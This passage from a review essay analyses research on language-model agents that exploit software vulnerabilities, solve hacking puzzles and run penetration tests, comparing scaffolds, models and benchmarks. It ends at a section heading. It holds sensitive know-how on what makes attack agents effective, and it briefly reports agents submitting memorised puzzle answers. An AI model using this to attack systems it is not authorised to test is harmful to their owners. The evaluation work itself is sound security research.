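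Every model made slower progress in the later turns. Yang and colleagues read the traces and found agents repeating earlier actions, overlooking recent observations and failing to recognise that a line of reasoning was unproductive. Yao and colleagues had seen similar problems on trivia questions, as had Happe and Cito on their virtual machine.

### Ten models in one scaffold

Success on puzzles written for students is weak evidence that an agent can exploit flaws in real products. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 publicly known vulnerabilities, 14 from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper. They affected websites, Python packages and software for managing containers, which are isolated environments for running programs. Eight were rated high or critical in severity. The one from the academic paper,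 ACIDRain, depends on the timing of simultaneous database requests, and thieves had used a form of it to take 50 million US dollars from a cryptocurrency exchange.

The scaffold was an existing implementation of ReAct from LangChain, a library for building agents. The agent could read the public description of the vulnerability and use a web browser, a command line, a search engine, a file editor and a tool for running code. There was no separate planner or team of agents. The whole agent took 91 lines of code, including debugging and logging.

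Fang and colleagues tested ten models in this scaffold, giving each model five attempts at each of the 15 vulnerabilities. GPT-4 exploited 13 of them at least once (a pass@5 of 86.7%) and succeeded in 40% of its attempts. GPT-3.5 and the eight open models exploited none.

Such a sharp divide is good evidence that the model mattered, since the scaffold was nearly the same throughout. It is less clear what the other models lacked. Fang and colleagues observed that GPT-3.5 and the open models seemed much worse at using tools, so some may have failed before their knowledge of security mattered. The OpenAI models, unlike the open ones, also connected to their tools through OpenAI's own interface for agents. That difference cannot explain why GPT-3.5 scored zero, since GPT-4 used the same interface.

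Two open-source security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, also scored zero. This comparison is weaker because neither tool could run on several of the targets, such as the Python packages. Happe and Cito point out in their review that ZAP suits only web vulnerabilities and that its results depend heavily on its settings. One of its automatic modes stops after a minute by default.

Fang and colleagues offered an explanation for each of GPT-4's two failures. Iris, a web application for investigating security incidents, relied on JavaScript for navigation, and the agent kept trying to use buttons and forms before taking the steps that made them available. The other vulnerability had a detailed description in Chinese, which may have confused the model because the agent's instructions were in English. One successful attack took 100 steps, 70 of which the agent spent navigating a WordPress site.

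When the researchers removed the public description, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 vulnerabilities (7%). It identified the right weakness at least once in five attempts for five vulnerabilities (33.3%) but failed to exploit four of them, so finding the flaw was the larger obstacle but not the only one.

The agent also took fewer actions without the description, averaging 21.3 compared with 24.3 with it. Fang and colleagues found that it usually picked one type of attack, such as SQL injection, and tried variations of it without going back to consider others. Happe and Cito had described the same fixation in a weaker model. Fang and colleagues suspected that the limited context window was partly responsible and suggested that a planner or a team of agents might help.

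The average run cost 3.52 dollars, almost all of it for the 347,000 tokens the model read. It read so many because its tools returned whole web pages and long logs. At a 40% success rate, each successful exploit cost 8.80 dollars, which Fang and colleagues compared with 25 dollars for half an hour of an expert's time. Both the hourly rate and the half-hour were estimates. The 8.80 dollars also excludes the time the researchers spent checking by hand whether each attack had worked.

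### The small sample and the withheld prompt

Each of the 15 vulnerabilities accounts for nearly seven percentage points of the success rate. Fang and colleagues used only flaws in open-source software that they could reproduce, so the 15 were not a random sample. Two of them were also closely related flaws in WordPress plugins and shared a CVE number. Even if the 15 had been a random sample of a much larger group, 13 successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 96%.

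Eleven of the vulnerabilities became public after GPT-4's training cutoff of 6 November 2023, and the agent exploited nine of them. It therefore could not have relied on memory of the published entries for most of its successes. But Happe and Cito warn in their review that cutoff dates are an imperfect safeguard, because research or exploits can circulate before the official entry appears. The agent also had a search engine, so it could have looked up information published after the cutoff.

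Fang and colleagues also state that, without a description, the agent identified 55.6% of the vulnerabilities published after the training data ended. That percentage is impossible with 11 vulnerabilities, although it matches five out of nine.

OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish their prompt, and they agreed to share it only on request. This makes the result hard to check, because others can rebuild most of the targets from the CVE numbers but not the agent. Fang and colleagues suggested that the prompt was largely responsible for their agent performing much better than a Google DeepMind agent had in similar work. If so, "GPT-4 in a plain ReAct loop" is an incomplete description of what they tested.

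### Had the agent copied published exploits?

In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) accepted that GPT-4 might have completed the tasks but disputed what this meant. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities (not necessarily the 11 that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended). The official US vulnerability database linked to them, and most were only a few lines long, so an agent with a search engine could have found and adapted one. On this reading, GPT-4 was a clever way of automating known attacks, and the experiment gave no evidence that it could devise new ones.

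Rohlf also gave GPT-4 only the public description of one vulnerability, with no internet access. GPT-4 failed because the description lacked a detail that the published exploits supplied. This informal trial covered a single case, but its result fits the argument. In another trial, GPT-4 explained the Chinese description without difficulty, which casts doubt on the reason Fang and colleagues gave for the failure on that vulnerability.

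TechSpot's report on the study, *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself*, offers some support for Rohlf. TechSpot stated that the agent needed both the full description and further information from the links in it. The headline wrongly calls the vulnerabilities zero-days, a term for those that have no fix yet.

The traces would probably have shown which account is right, but Fang and colleagues did not release them. The drop to 7% without the description fits either account, because an agent that does not know which flaw is present cannot look up the exploit. The failure of the other nine models is harder to reconcile with Rohlf's account. They had the same search tool and still exploited nothing, so even finding, adapting and running a published exploit required abilities that GPT-4 had and they lacked.

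Copying matters a great deal for a claim about the model's skill, but much less for an owner who has not installed a patch, because an attacker can also search the web.

Fang and colleagues do not appear to have answered Rohlf directly, but a later benchmark from the same group dealt with some of the weaknesses. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *CVE-Bench* that the earlier sets contained too few vulnerabilities and too few types of attack. Theirs had 40 critical flaws in web applications. They prepared a working exploit for each, graded the agents automatically and released the code.

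The results were far lower. Even with descriptions of the vulnerabilities, a simple loop taken from *Cybench*, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, exploited only one of the 40 (2.5%) in five attempts. Zhu and colleagues thought the loop suited puzzles with a clear target better than applications that an agent first had to explore. The paper gives the best agent's success rate with descriptions as 13% in one place and 25% in another. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the rate as 12.5%, which supports the lower figure, and notes that a later audit found problems in the original evaluation design.

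The contrast shows that 87% was not a typical success rate for one-day vulnerabilities at the time. The two benchmarks differ in their targets, tools and grading, so GPT-4o's lower score does not mean it was worse than GPT-4.

Rohlf's broader view, that there was little evidence of models exploiting complex or new flaws, was reasonable in April 2024, but later models have made it outdated. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had built 8 working exploits across 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser. In *ExploitGym*, an agent receives an input that triggers a flaw and must develop a full exploit. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 of 898 cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 120.

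### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

In the study by Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 made five attempts at each of 15 vulnerabilities. About 30 of the 75 runs succeeded, a rate of 40%. Those successes covered 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities, which gives the study's other success rate, 86.7%.

Suppose that every vulnerability had been equally difficult, with a 40% chance of success on each attempt, and that the attempts were independent. The chance of failing five times in a row would be $0.6^5$, so the chance of at least one success would be

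$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92$$

The agent would then be expected to exploit 92% of the vulnerabilities, or 13.8 out of 15, slightly more than it did.

Uneven difficulty lowers the expected result. If task $i$ has its own chance of success $p_i$, the expected score over $N$ tasks is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

An extra attempt raises this score only when it solves a task that all the earlier attempts failed. Extra attempts therefore add little on easy tasks, where an earlier attempt has usually succeeded, and nothing on impossible ones. If an agent has an 80% chance of success per attempt on half the tasks and no chance on the other half, its average per attempt is still 40%, but its pass@5 is only about 50%, because it solves nearly all of the first half and none of the second.

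Applying the simple formula to an average over many tasks therefore gives a figure that is too high unless all the tasks are equally difficult. Chen and colleagues warned about a separate error, which makes the result too low.

In the study by Fang and colleagues, the agent failed every attempt on two of the 15 vulnerabilities. If those two were impossible for it and the other 13 were equally difficult, its chance of success on each of the 13 would be 46% per attempt, and the expected pass@5 would be 83%. If all 15 were equally difficult, the expected pass@5 would be 92%. The actual figure, 87%, lies between the two, but 15 tasks are too few to distinguish these cases, since equal difficulty would produce 13 or fewer successes about one time in three. The specific obstacles in the two failed tasks are better evidence of uneven difficulty than the gap between 92% and 87%.

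A larger experiment shows the effect clearly. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) ran a basic loop on 85 of the InterCode-CTF puzzles, first with one attempt per puzzle and then with up to ten, resetting the agent and its environment between attempts. The table compares the results with those expected if all the puzzles were equally difficult.

| Agent and test | Tasks | Success per attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted from equal difficulty | Solved at least once |
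|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one-day vulnerabilities | 15 | 40% | 5 | 92% | 87% |
| GPT-4, InterCode-CTF | 85 | 47% | 10 | 99.8% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, InterCode-CTF | 85 | 31% | 10 | 97% | 51% |

The single-attempt figures for InterCode-CTF are somewhat uncertain, but not enough to explain gaps of nearly 40 and 50 percentage points. GPT-4 failed all ten attempts at each of 32 puzzles. A puzzle with even a 20% chance of success per attempt would have been solved within ten attempts about 89% of the time, so most of those 32 must have been close to impossible for that agent, and more attempts would have helped very little.

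### Palisade's plain agents

Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research then changed the agent, starting from a loop close to the original InterCode one. The agent could take ten actions and saw only its last five, with each output cut off after 500 characters. Under these conditions, the newer GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 puzzles in one attempt, fewer than GPT-4's 40. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 49.

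The traces showed some ordinary problems. Agents found flags but ran out of turns before submitting them, and they tried to use programs that weren't installed. The researchers kept the basic loop but gave the agent its full history, allowed outputs of up to 3,500 characters, added turns and installed the missing programs. They also made GPT-4o answer in a fixed format so that the scaffold could reliably parse its commands.

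They then tried several ways of organising the model's reasoning. Their first ReAct agent, in which GPT-4o wrote a thought before each of ten actions, solved 83% of the puzzles, apparently in a single attempt. The same model had solved 31% in the original loop, but the gain combines the effects of the thoughts and the repairs. An agent with the same repairs but with a plan written at the start and another midway did worse than ReAct, which suggests that the thoughts helped.

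A more elaborate method, Tree of Thoughts, generated five possible actions at a time, tried them all and continued from the two most promising results. It did not beat ReAct with planning. Turtayev and colleagues found that running ReAct several times worked better on these puzzles.

Their best agent added one planning step, which o1-preview wrote before the twelfth turn. With 30 turns and five attempts, it solved 81 of the 85 puzzles, or 95%. The researchers then ran an ablation study, changing one part of this agent at a time to see what mattered.

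| Version of the agent, with five attempts | Puzzles solved out of 85 |
|---|---|
| Best agent | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No additional programs installed | 78 |
| Commands limited to 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No fixed output format | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini writes the thoughts and actions | 71 |

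Using the weaker GPT-4o-mini caused the largest drop, ten puzzles. This may understate the model's importance, since the agent still received its plan from o1-preview. The fixed output format had the next largest effect, ahead of planning. Most of the other differences were two to four puzzles and could easily be due to chance. The plain ReAct agent, without planning, still solved 78.

The ablation can understate how much each part contributes. It removes each part from an otherwise strong agent, so the remaining parts can make up for the loss. The agent also gets five attempts, so without the additional programs it may fail more often but still succeed once, and the table would not show the difference.

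GPT-4o-mini's score also suggests that stronger models alone don't explain the progress in this period. With the improved scaffold, this small model solved 71 puzzles in five attempts, while GPT-4 had solved 53 in ten attempts with the original loop. In an earlier Google DeepMind test, Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 puzzles from a similar selection. Turtayev and colleagues argued that such results reflected the scaffold's limits as much as the model's, and called on evaluators to try harder to bring out what a model can do.

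### The excluded puzzles and signs of memorised answers

The 95% score leaves out 15 of the original 100 puzzles. Twelve depended on internet resources that were no longer available, two required the agent to look at images, and in one the correct answer no longer matched the website that contained it. These exclusions were fair, but they changed the mix of puzzles, as the results by category show.

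| Category | GPT-4 in 2023 | Palisade's best agent in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General skills | 20 of 33 | 29 of 29 |
| Reverse engineering (working out how a program functions) | 7 of 27 | 25 of 26 |
| Cryptography | 4 of 19 | 14 of 15 |
| Forensics (recovering information from files and records) | 7 of 15 | 10 of 12 |
| Binary exploitation (attacking compiled programs) | 0 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Web exploitation | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

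Scores improved greatly in reverse engineering and cryptography, across a reasonable number of puzzles. The perfect scores in the last two rows come from only three puzzles in total. Turtayev and colleagues describe both categories as saturated, meaning too easy to measure further progress. That is true of this set, but three puzzles are very weak evidence about web attacks or binary exploitation in general. In 2023, half of GPT-4's successes were in general skills, a category that includes many tasks that are not really attacks.

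The researchers also worried that the models' training data included some of the answers. When an agent using GPT-3.5 was stuck, it occasionally submitted a flag from another puzzle. In another run, an agent visited a web address from a different puzzle and returned that puzzle's flag. The address appeared nowhere in the agent's own task, so it most likely came from the training data.

To check whether the training data had included the puzzles, Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving them. It got nine right. Seven took only one or two turns, and the other two took longer. The researchers interpreted the seven quick solutions as a sign that those puzzles were simply easy. They concluded that the training data probably included some of the puzzles, but they could not prove it.

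Counting all nine as failures would still leave the best agent with at least 72 of 85, or 85%, so memorised flags alone probably cannot explain the result. But this test would miss a model that remembered a published explanation of how to find the flag but not the flag itself. Researchers examined this problem more closely in 2026. Turtayev and colleagues suggested that familiarity with the puzzles might also explain part of the gap between OpenAI's models and Gemini.

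### A plain loop against EnIGMA

The previous best result on InterCode-CTF came from EnIGMA, an agent that Abramovich and colleagues introduced in September 2024. According to Turtayev and colleagues, it solved 72 of 100 puzzles. Its scaffold included tools for working inside interactive programs, which wait for further input as they run. Turtayev and colleagues gave their own agents no interactive tools, not even a text editor, so the agents used basic commands to change files.

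The gap between 95% and 72% exaggerates the plain loop's advantage. EnIGMA's score counts all 100 puzzles, including the 15 that Palisade excluded as unsolvable, so EnIGMA solved at most 72 of the other 85, or 85%. Palisade's first ReAct agent solved 83%, so the two agents may have been about equal before Palisade added planning, more turns and more attempts.

That shows agents did not need EnIGMA's special tools to do well on these puzzles. The tools might still have helped, but Turtayev and colleagues did not add them to their agent and measure the difference. Puzzles that an agent can often finish in one or two turns are also a poor test of a scaffold that Abramovich and colleagues designed for longer interactions with a program.

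## 2023 to early 2026: planning, memory and several agents around the loop

Many of the puzzles in Palisade's test took an agent only a few turns, but an attack on a company network can take hundreds of actions, and the plain loop's weaknesses matter more in longer attacks. Early agents lost track of what they had found, kept trying one type of attack and repeated actions that had already failed. Researchers responded by adding software around the loop to plan the attack, store the agent's findings or divide the work among several agents. By early 2026 it was unclear whether these additions still helped or had mainly compensated for the weaknesses of earlier models.

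### What each addition was for

In 2023, PentestGPT gave the model a plan structured as a tree, with the target at the root and possible lines of attack as branches. The tree helped the model keep track of the whole test while working on one detail. He et al. describe three modules: one updates the tree, another turns a chosen branch into concrete steps, and the third condenses the output of security tools. A person had to carry out every step and type the results back in. On 13 practice machines, this system completed 58.6% more subtasks than GPT-4 did without it. But the tree was text that the model rewrote, so a faulty update could damage the plan.

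AutoPT restricts the agent with a state machine, a fixed set of stages with rules for moving from one to the next. The model has fewer options at each stage, so it has less opportunity to stray from the task. AutoPT had a success rate of 41% on web targets, against 22% for a ReAct agent, according to He and colleagues. The stages keep the work in a sensible order, but Deng and colleagues point out that this structure doesn't help the agent judge whether a line of attack is worth pursuing.

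VulnBot divides the work by phase, with separate agents for reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation, so each agent works with a shorter history than a single agent would accumulate. It keeps a graph of which tasks depend on which others, rather than a tree, so it can schedule independent tasks in parallel. Another component shortens each tool's output before it enters the history. However, each handover between agents can lose a detail that a later agent needs.

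In Cochise, by Happe and Cito, a top-level agent plans the attack and sets tasks. A lower level carries them out and reports back, so the planner does not have to read every line of output. Cochise specialises in Active Directory, the Microsoft software that many companies use to manage their users and computers. It is designed for an attacker already inside the network and includes attack techniques for that setting that general systems lack.

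Some systems also use retrieval, which means searching a collection of documents and adding the relevant passages to the context. Retrieval can supply facts that the model never learned or that became public after its training. PentestAgent (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, looks up known vulnerabilities online for each service it finds. It had a success rate of 74.2% on 67 targets, according to He and colleagues. They also cite an agent that solved 73 InterCode-CTF puzzles, up from 39, after its developers added both retrieval and an interactive environment, so retrieval may account for only part of the improvement.

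Reflection is a step after an error in which the model analyzes what went wrong before it tries again. Without this step, an agent may repeat the failed action with small changes. VulnBot classifies the cause as a misused tool or a bad strategy and responds accordingly. In a test of Linux privilege escalation that He and colleagues cite, reflection raised the success rate from 33% to 66%.

### Five systems on the same models

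Most of these figures come from the developers' own tests, which used different targets and models, so they are weak evidence of which addition helps most. In February 2026, Deng and colleagues published a more even comparison, running PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent, VulnBot and Cochise on the same four models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.

They used three benchmarks. The first was a public set of 104 web puzzles, made by the security company XBOW, that typically take one to three steps. The second was a set of 13 practice machines, on which the agent has to get from a first scan to full control. The third was GOAD, the simulated company network with five Windows hosts. Each system tried each benchmark three times with each model, and the best try counted. The table shows the results for the two OpenAI models.

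| System | Web tasks, GPT-4o | Web tasks, GPT-5 | Machines (of 13), GPT-4o | Machines (of 13), GPT-5 | GOAD hosts (of 5), GPT-4o | GOAD hosts (of 5), GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27% | 42% | 5 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| AutoPT | 28% | 40% | 4 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| PentestAgent | 34% | 49% | 6 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| VulnBot | 39% | 45% | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Cochise | 34% | 43% | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Deng and colleagues concluded that the systems converge as models improve. On the web tasks, scores ranged from 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and from 40% to 49% with GPT-5. The gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 44% to 22.5% of the lowest score. In percentage points it shrank only from 12 to 9, and a three-point change is about as large as the variation between runs reported elsewhere in the study. Part of the relative drop also comes from the rise in all the scores, since an unchanged 12-point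 gap would still have fallen to 30% of the lowest score.

The claim is weaker still on the 13 machines. Deng and colleagues state that the gap narrowed from two machines (4 to 6) to one (7 to 8), but the second range leaves out Cochise, which stayed at 4 with every model. With Cochise included, the gap widened to four machines. The researchers discuss Cochise's narrow specialism separately, but the convergence they describe applies only to the four general systems.

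The table is better evidence that the model matters. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 raised the average score on the web tasks by 11 points, almost as much as the 12-point gap between the worst and best systems with GPT-4o. PentestGPT and PentestAgent each improved by 15 points but VulnBot improved by only 6, so PentestAgent overtook VulnBot. The best scaffold for one model may therefore not be the best for another.

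Cochise's results suggest that specialised knowledge remained useful with a newer model. It was the only system to capture a GOAD host with GPT-4o, and it was still one host ahead with GPT-5. That lead is small, but GOAD is the setting Happe and Cito designed Cochise for.

### Workarounds or lasting needs

Deng and colleagues argue that much of the earlier work made up for the limits of 2023's models. PentestGPT condensed tool output because the model could read so little at once, and context windows have since grown much larger. Systems divided the work among several agents partly because one agent struggled to follow long instructions, and they retrieved manuals because models did not know the tools. If newer models can do these things unaided, the extra software adds cost and new ways to fail without adding much ability.

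One of their own results supports this argument. As a baseline for a later experiment, they ran a plain loop with command-line access on GPT-5.2 in extended reasoning mode. It solved 54% of the web tasks. With the same model and mode, PentestGPT solved 53%, AutoPT 50%, VulnBot 56% and PentestAgent 61%. On the longer benchmarks, the plain loop compromised 8 machines and 2 hosts, while the earlier systems compromised 7 to 9 machines and 1 or 2 hosts. By this point, most of the earlier systems had little or no advantage over a plain loop.

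The opposing argument is that some difficulties come from the task and will outlast any particular model. In a long attack, an attacker must decide how much effort each line of attack deserves and remember a password until it becomes useful. Deng and colleagues, who classed 58% of a sample of failed runs as planning or memory problems, also make this argument. They see the older additions as temporary fixes but believe better planning and a memory outside the model would remain useful.

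One test used to support the case for external memory measured how well models follow instructions as the context window fills up. Accuracy stayed above 90% until the window was about 40% full, then fell to 78% at 60% full and 61% at 80%. So a model may overlook a password even when it is still in the context. The test used GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, so it can't show that the problem is permanent.

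Planning has some independent support. In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues tested five additions, including a memory of the whole attack, on designs ranging from a single agent to several modules. According to He and colleagues, adaptive planning improved the performance of an existing agent, AutoAttacker, by 27.1%.

### PentestGPT v2

Deng and colleagues then built PentestGPT v2 based on their diagnosis. It is a single agent with standard interfaces to 38 security tools and a store of findings outside the context window. Its planner estimates how difficult each line of attack is and uses the estimates to decide where to focus.

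With Claude Opus 4.5 in extended reasoning mode, PentestGPT v2 solved 91% of the web tasks and compromised 12 of the 13 machines and 4 of the 5 GOAD hosts. No earlier system, with any model in this second comparison, solved more than 61% of the web tasks or compromised more than 9 machines or 2 hosts.

Deng and colleagues reran the earlier systems on the same new models, so different models do not explain that gap. On the web tasks, PentestGPT v2 led the best earlier system by 31 points with Opus 4.5, 24 with GPT-5.2 and 25 with Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models do account for much of the improvement over time. The original PentestGPT solved 27% with GPT-4o and 54% with Opus 4.5, a gain of 27 points, and replacing the scaffold as well added another 37. Changing the scaffold before the model might have given a different split, but nobody reported a result for PentestGPT v2 with GPT-4o.

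The 91% is the best of three trials, which averaged 89%. More importantly, the earlier systems kept their original tools and default settings, while PentestGPT v2 had better tools as well as a different planner and memory, so its lead reflects all three. The researchers were also comparing their own system with other people's, which they may not have tuned as well as the original developers could.

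The GOAD comparison is also incomplete because Deng and colleagues left Cochise out of the second round, reasoning that its specialism would make the contest uneven. Cochise had been the best of the earlier systems on GOAD, and its score had doubled from one host to two when it moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. "At most 2" is accurate for the runs that took place, but Cochise was not tested with GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.5, and nobody knows how it would have scored.

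To separate the parts, the researchers started with the plain loop and added one component at a time, using GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning.

| Version | Web tasks | Machines (of 13) | GOAD hosts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With the tool interfaces | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With the planner as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With the memory as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Better tools helped most on the short web tasks and not at all on GOAD, where the planner and the memory each added one host. This fits the view that longer attacks depend more on planning and memory, but the GOAD evidence is only two additional hosts on a single network. The memory was also added after the planner and might have contributed less without it.

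PentestGPT v2 also entered a live season on Hack The Box, a platform for practising attacks. Using Claude Opus 4.1, it completed 10 of 13 machines and placed in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. It solved all eight easy and medium machines, two of the three hard ones and neither of the two in the highest difficulty category. Memorised walkthroughs could hardly explain this result, because the solutions stayed unpublished until the season ended. But no plain agent was tested on the same machines, so the result doesn't show how much of the success came from the scaffold.

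### Ordinary coding agents on the same web tasks

A plain loop written for comparison may be a poor baseline. *Baselines Before Architecture*, a Kroda Labs paper by Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), compared specialised systems with coding agents that software developers already used. These agents write scripts, run them, read the output and try again, as a person would with many web puzzles. They have no planner, vulnerability database or team of agents designed for security.

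Dhakal and colleagues first ran three coding agents, all using GPT-5, through the 104 XBOW tasks twice. OpenAI's Codex solved 67% on average, OpenCode 53% and Pi 50%. So the scaffold mattered even among agents that weren't designed for hacking. OpenCode and Pi stopped earlier on many failed attempts, which made them cheaper but gave them less chance to recover from a bad start.

All three averages are higher than PentestAgent's 49%, the best result with GPT-5 in the comparison by Deng and colleagues. The two studies used different settings, and Dhakal and colleagues had to repair about 40 of the targets, so the size of the difference is unreliable. Even so, this is a poor result for scaffolds designed specifically for penetration testing.

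The researchers then compared Codex's scores with those published for two specialised systems, PentestGPT v2 and MAPTA, on the closest available models. MAPTA uses separate roles to coordinate the attack, carry it out and check the result.

| Model | Codex, average of two passes | Codex, solved in at least one pass | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 77.9% | MAPTA, 76.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 88.5% | PentestGPT v2, 85.0% |
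| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | None tested |

With GPT-5.2, PentestGPT v2 scored 85%, which was 5.2 points ahead of Codex. This overstates its lead, because the 85% is the best of three trials and the Codex figure is an average. PentestGPT v2 averaged 83%, which reduces the lead to about three points. Codex with GPT-5.5, without any security software around it, exceeded the 91% that PentestGPT v2 had achieved with Opus 4.5.

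The plain loop in the table of added components solved 54% with GPT-5.2, and Codex solved 80% with the same family of model. If the two tests are roughly comparable, a well-made general scaffold would account for about 26 of the 31 points that Deng and colleagues gained by adding tools, a planner and memory. Any good coding agent may therefore provide much of the same benefit on short web tasks.

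Specialised scaffolds may still save money. MAPTA cost about 21 cents per task, compared with 27 cents for Codex with the same model. PentestGPT v2 had a median cost of 18 cents and Codex with GPT-5.2 had an average cost of 49 cents, but these figures are not comparable because a failed Codex task cost nearly six times as much as a solved one, which raises the average far above the typical cost.

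Adding instructions to the prompt did not work as a substitute for a specialised scaffold. Codex solved 70 tasks in each of two passes with its ordinary prompt, compared with 64 and 58 with a detailed security prompt and 60 and 68 with a broader one. Both added prompts also cost more. Two passes are too few to show that such prompts do harm, but there was no sign that they helped.

All of this evidence concerns puzzles on a single web application. An agent that needs to remember only a few findings has little use for a separate memory, so the study doesn't show whether one helps on a network with many hosts. However, newer models in simple scaffolds made progress on long simulated attacks during 2026, which weakens the case for elaborate scaffolds there too.

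### Can any component be dropped?

A July 2026 survey by He and colleagues, covering 81 papers, seems to contradict this. It identifies four recurring components: planning, memory, connections to tools, and reflection. They write that "none of the four components can be safely omitted", because each prevents a type of failure that the others cannot. They also attribute progress to specific design improvements rather than to better models alone. Gelei Deng, who led the work on both versions of PentestGPT, co-wrote the survey.

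The survey by He and colleagues draws on experiments in which developers removed a part of their own system and the score fell. Removing the planner from D-CIPHER, an agent for security puzzles, reduced its success rate from 19% to 14%. Such an experiment shows that the part helped one system, with one model, on one test, which doesn't establish that every agent needs it. Developers also tend to publish results for parts that worked. The survey itself notes that some systems score above 70% on purpose-built tests but below 30% on a shared one.

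Bouchari and colleagues' results on web challenges are a fairly direct counterexample. Their simplest and most complex agents solved the same number of challenges at least once, although the simplest had neither a planner nor an evaluator to criticise its proposed actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, matched that number with only one attempt at each challenge.

Leaving them out made the simplest agent less consistent. The full version averaged 24 steps instead of 32 and cost 59 cents per challenge instead of 90, partly because it gave up sooner on attacks that weren't working. But it took almost three times as long, at about 15 minutes per run. For an organisation that tests the same application every night, consistency and lower cost could matter more than solving slightly more challenges.

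*Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) had a similar ceiling effect on one of its practice machines. Every version of its agent succeeded on that machine, so the researchers could use it only to compare efficiency.

The best design also seems to depend on the attack. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) compared five open-source agents on 50 web vulnerabilities. It gave them correct information about the target so that mistakes in reconnaissance would not hide their ability to exploit a flaw. Designs with several agents did better on attacks that required a long sequence of interactions, while single agents did better on short ones. Graph-based designs did better on flaws that involved access across several user sessions.

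The survey's claim is more convincing as a list of functions. An agent on a long attack does need to plan, remember, use tools and recover from errors, but the model may perform some of these functions itself, and a good general scaffold may perform others. Developers can also train a model for the work. After reinforcement learning, a model described by He and colleagues, with only 4 billion parameters, succeeded in 95.8% of Linux privilege-escalation tests within 20 rounds. It nearly matched Claude Opus at less than a hundredth of the running cost, though only on this narrow task.

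### One scaffold, 19 models and 300 servers

In the largest test of how much the model contributes, *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models from 12 companies with the same scaffold against 300 simulated servers. The team, mostly from Fudan University, deliberately kept the scaffold general. It had a planning step before each action, three common security tools, the full record of the last three turns and a summary of everything earlier. The agent received the target's address but no information about its services or weaknesses.

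Each server ran one vulnerable service alongside either one or three services without known flaws. An agent succeeded if it gained interactive control of the server, typically within 40 steps or 40 minutes. This task is closer to a real break-in than recovering a flag, because the agent has to find out which service is worth attacking. Each model had three attempts at each server and needed to succeed only once.

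The choice of model affected the success rate much more than the number of harmless services did. On the servers with one harmless service, Gemini 3 Pro Preview succeeded on 69.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 68.0%. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that anyone can download, reached 53.3%, slightly ahead of GPT-5.2 at 50.0%. Qwen2.5-72B, from 2024, came last with 12.0%. With three harmless services, the models ranged from 10.7% to 68.7%, and the average over all models fell from about 39% to 36%.

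Models with greater general ability also tended to succeed more often. Luo and colleagues compared their results with scores on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, for the 14 models that had one. The correlation was 0.89 for the simpler servers and 0.83 for the others, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Special training in hacking isn't needed to explain these results. The models with high general scores were also mostly newer, and their developers may have given them more practice with tools.

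*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), the repeated-run study with widely varying success rates, is evidence for the same conclusion because its agents used different models against one target.

Luo and colleagues built the 300 servers from 30 vulnerabilities, combining each with ten different sets of harmless services. A model that can exploit one of these vulnerabilities will probably succeed on several of the ten servers that contain it, so the percentages are less precise than they would be with 300 independent tests.

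The fixed scaffold still affected the results. Its tools included ready-made exploits for many of the flaws but not all, which made some servers almost impossible to compromise. The tools could also make up for gaps in a model's knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro Preview exploited a flaw that became public in April 2025, three months after its training data ended, because it recognised the service and found a matching exploit in the toolset.

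Even the ranking of models may depend on the scaffold and the task. Gemini 3 Pro came first on the 300 servers, but in the comparison by Deng and colleagues, with extended reasoning switched on, it had the lowest web-task score of the three models in all five scaffolds. The results from Luo and colleagues are strong evidence that the model matters for breaking in. But they stopped each run once the agent controlled one server, so they didn't test the longer work of moving through a network, where the case for planning and external memory is strongest.

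## 2024 to 2026: where runs fail and why

A different model or scaffold changes how many tasks an agent solves, but the score alone does not show which weakness the change removed. To find out, several groups between 2024 and 2026 read the traces of penetration-testing agents' failed runs and sorted the failures into categories. Their labels differ, but together they describe seven recurring problems: forgetting, committing too early, endless reconnaissance, repetition, malformed actions, invented facts and stopping too soon. A run can have several of these problems, and one often leads to another.

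### How the loop breaks down

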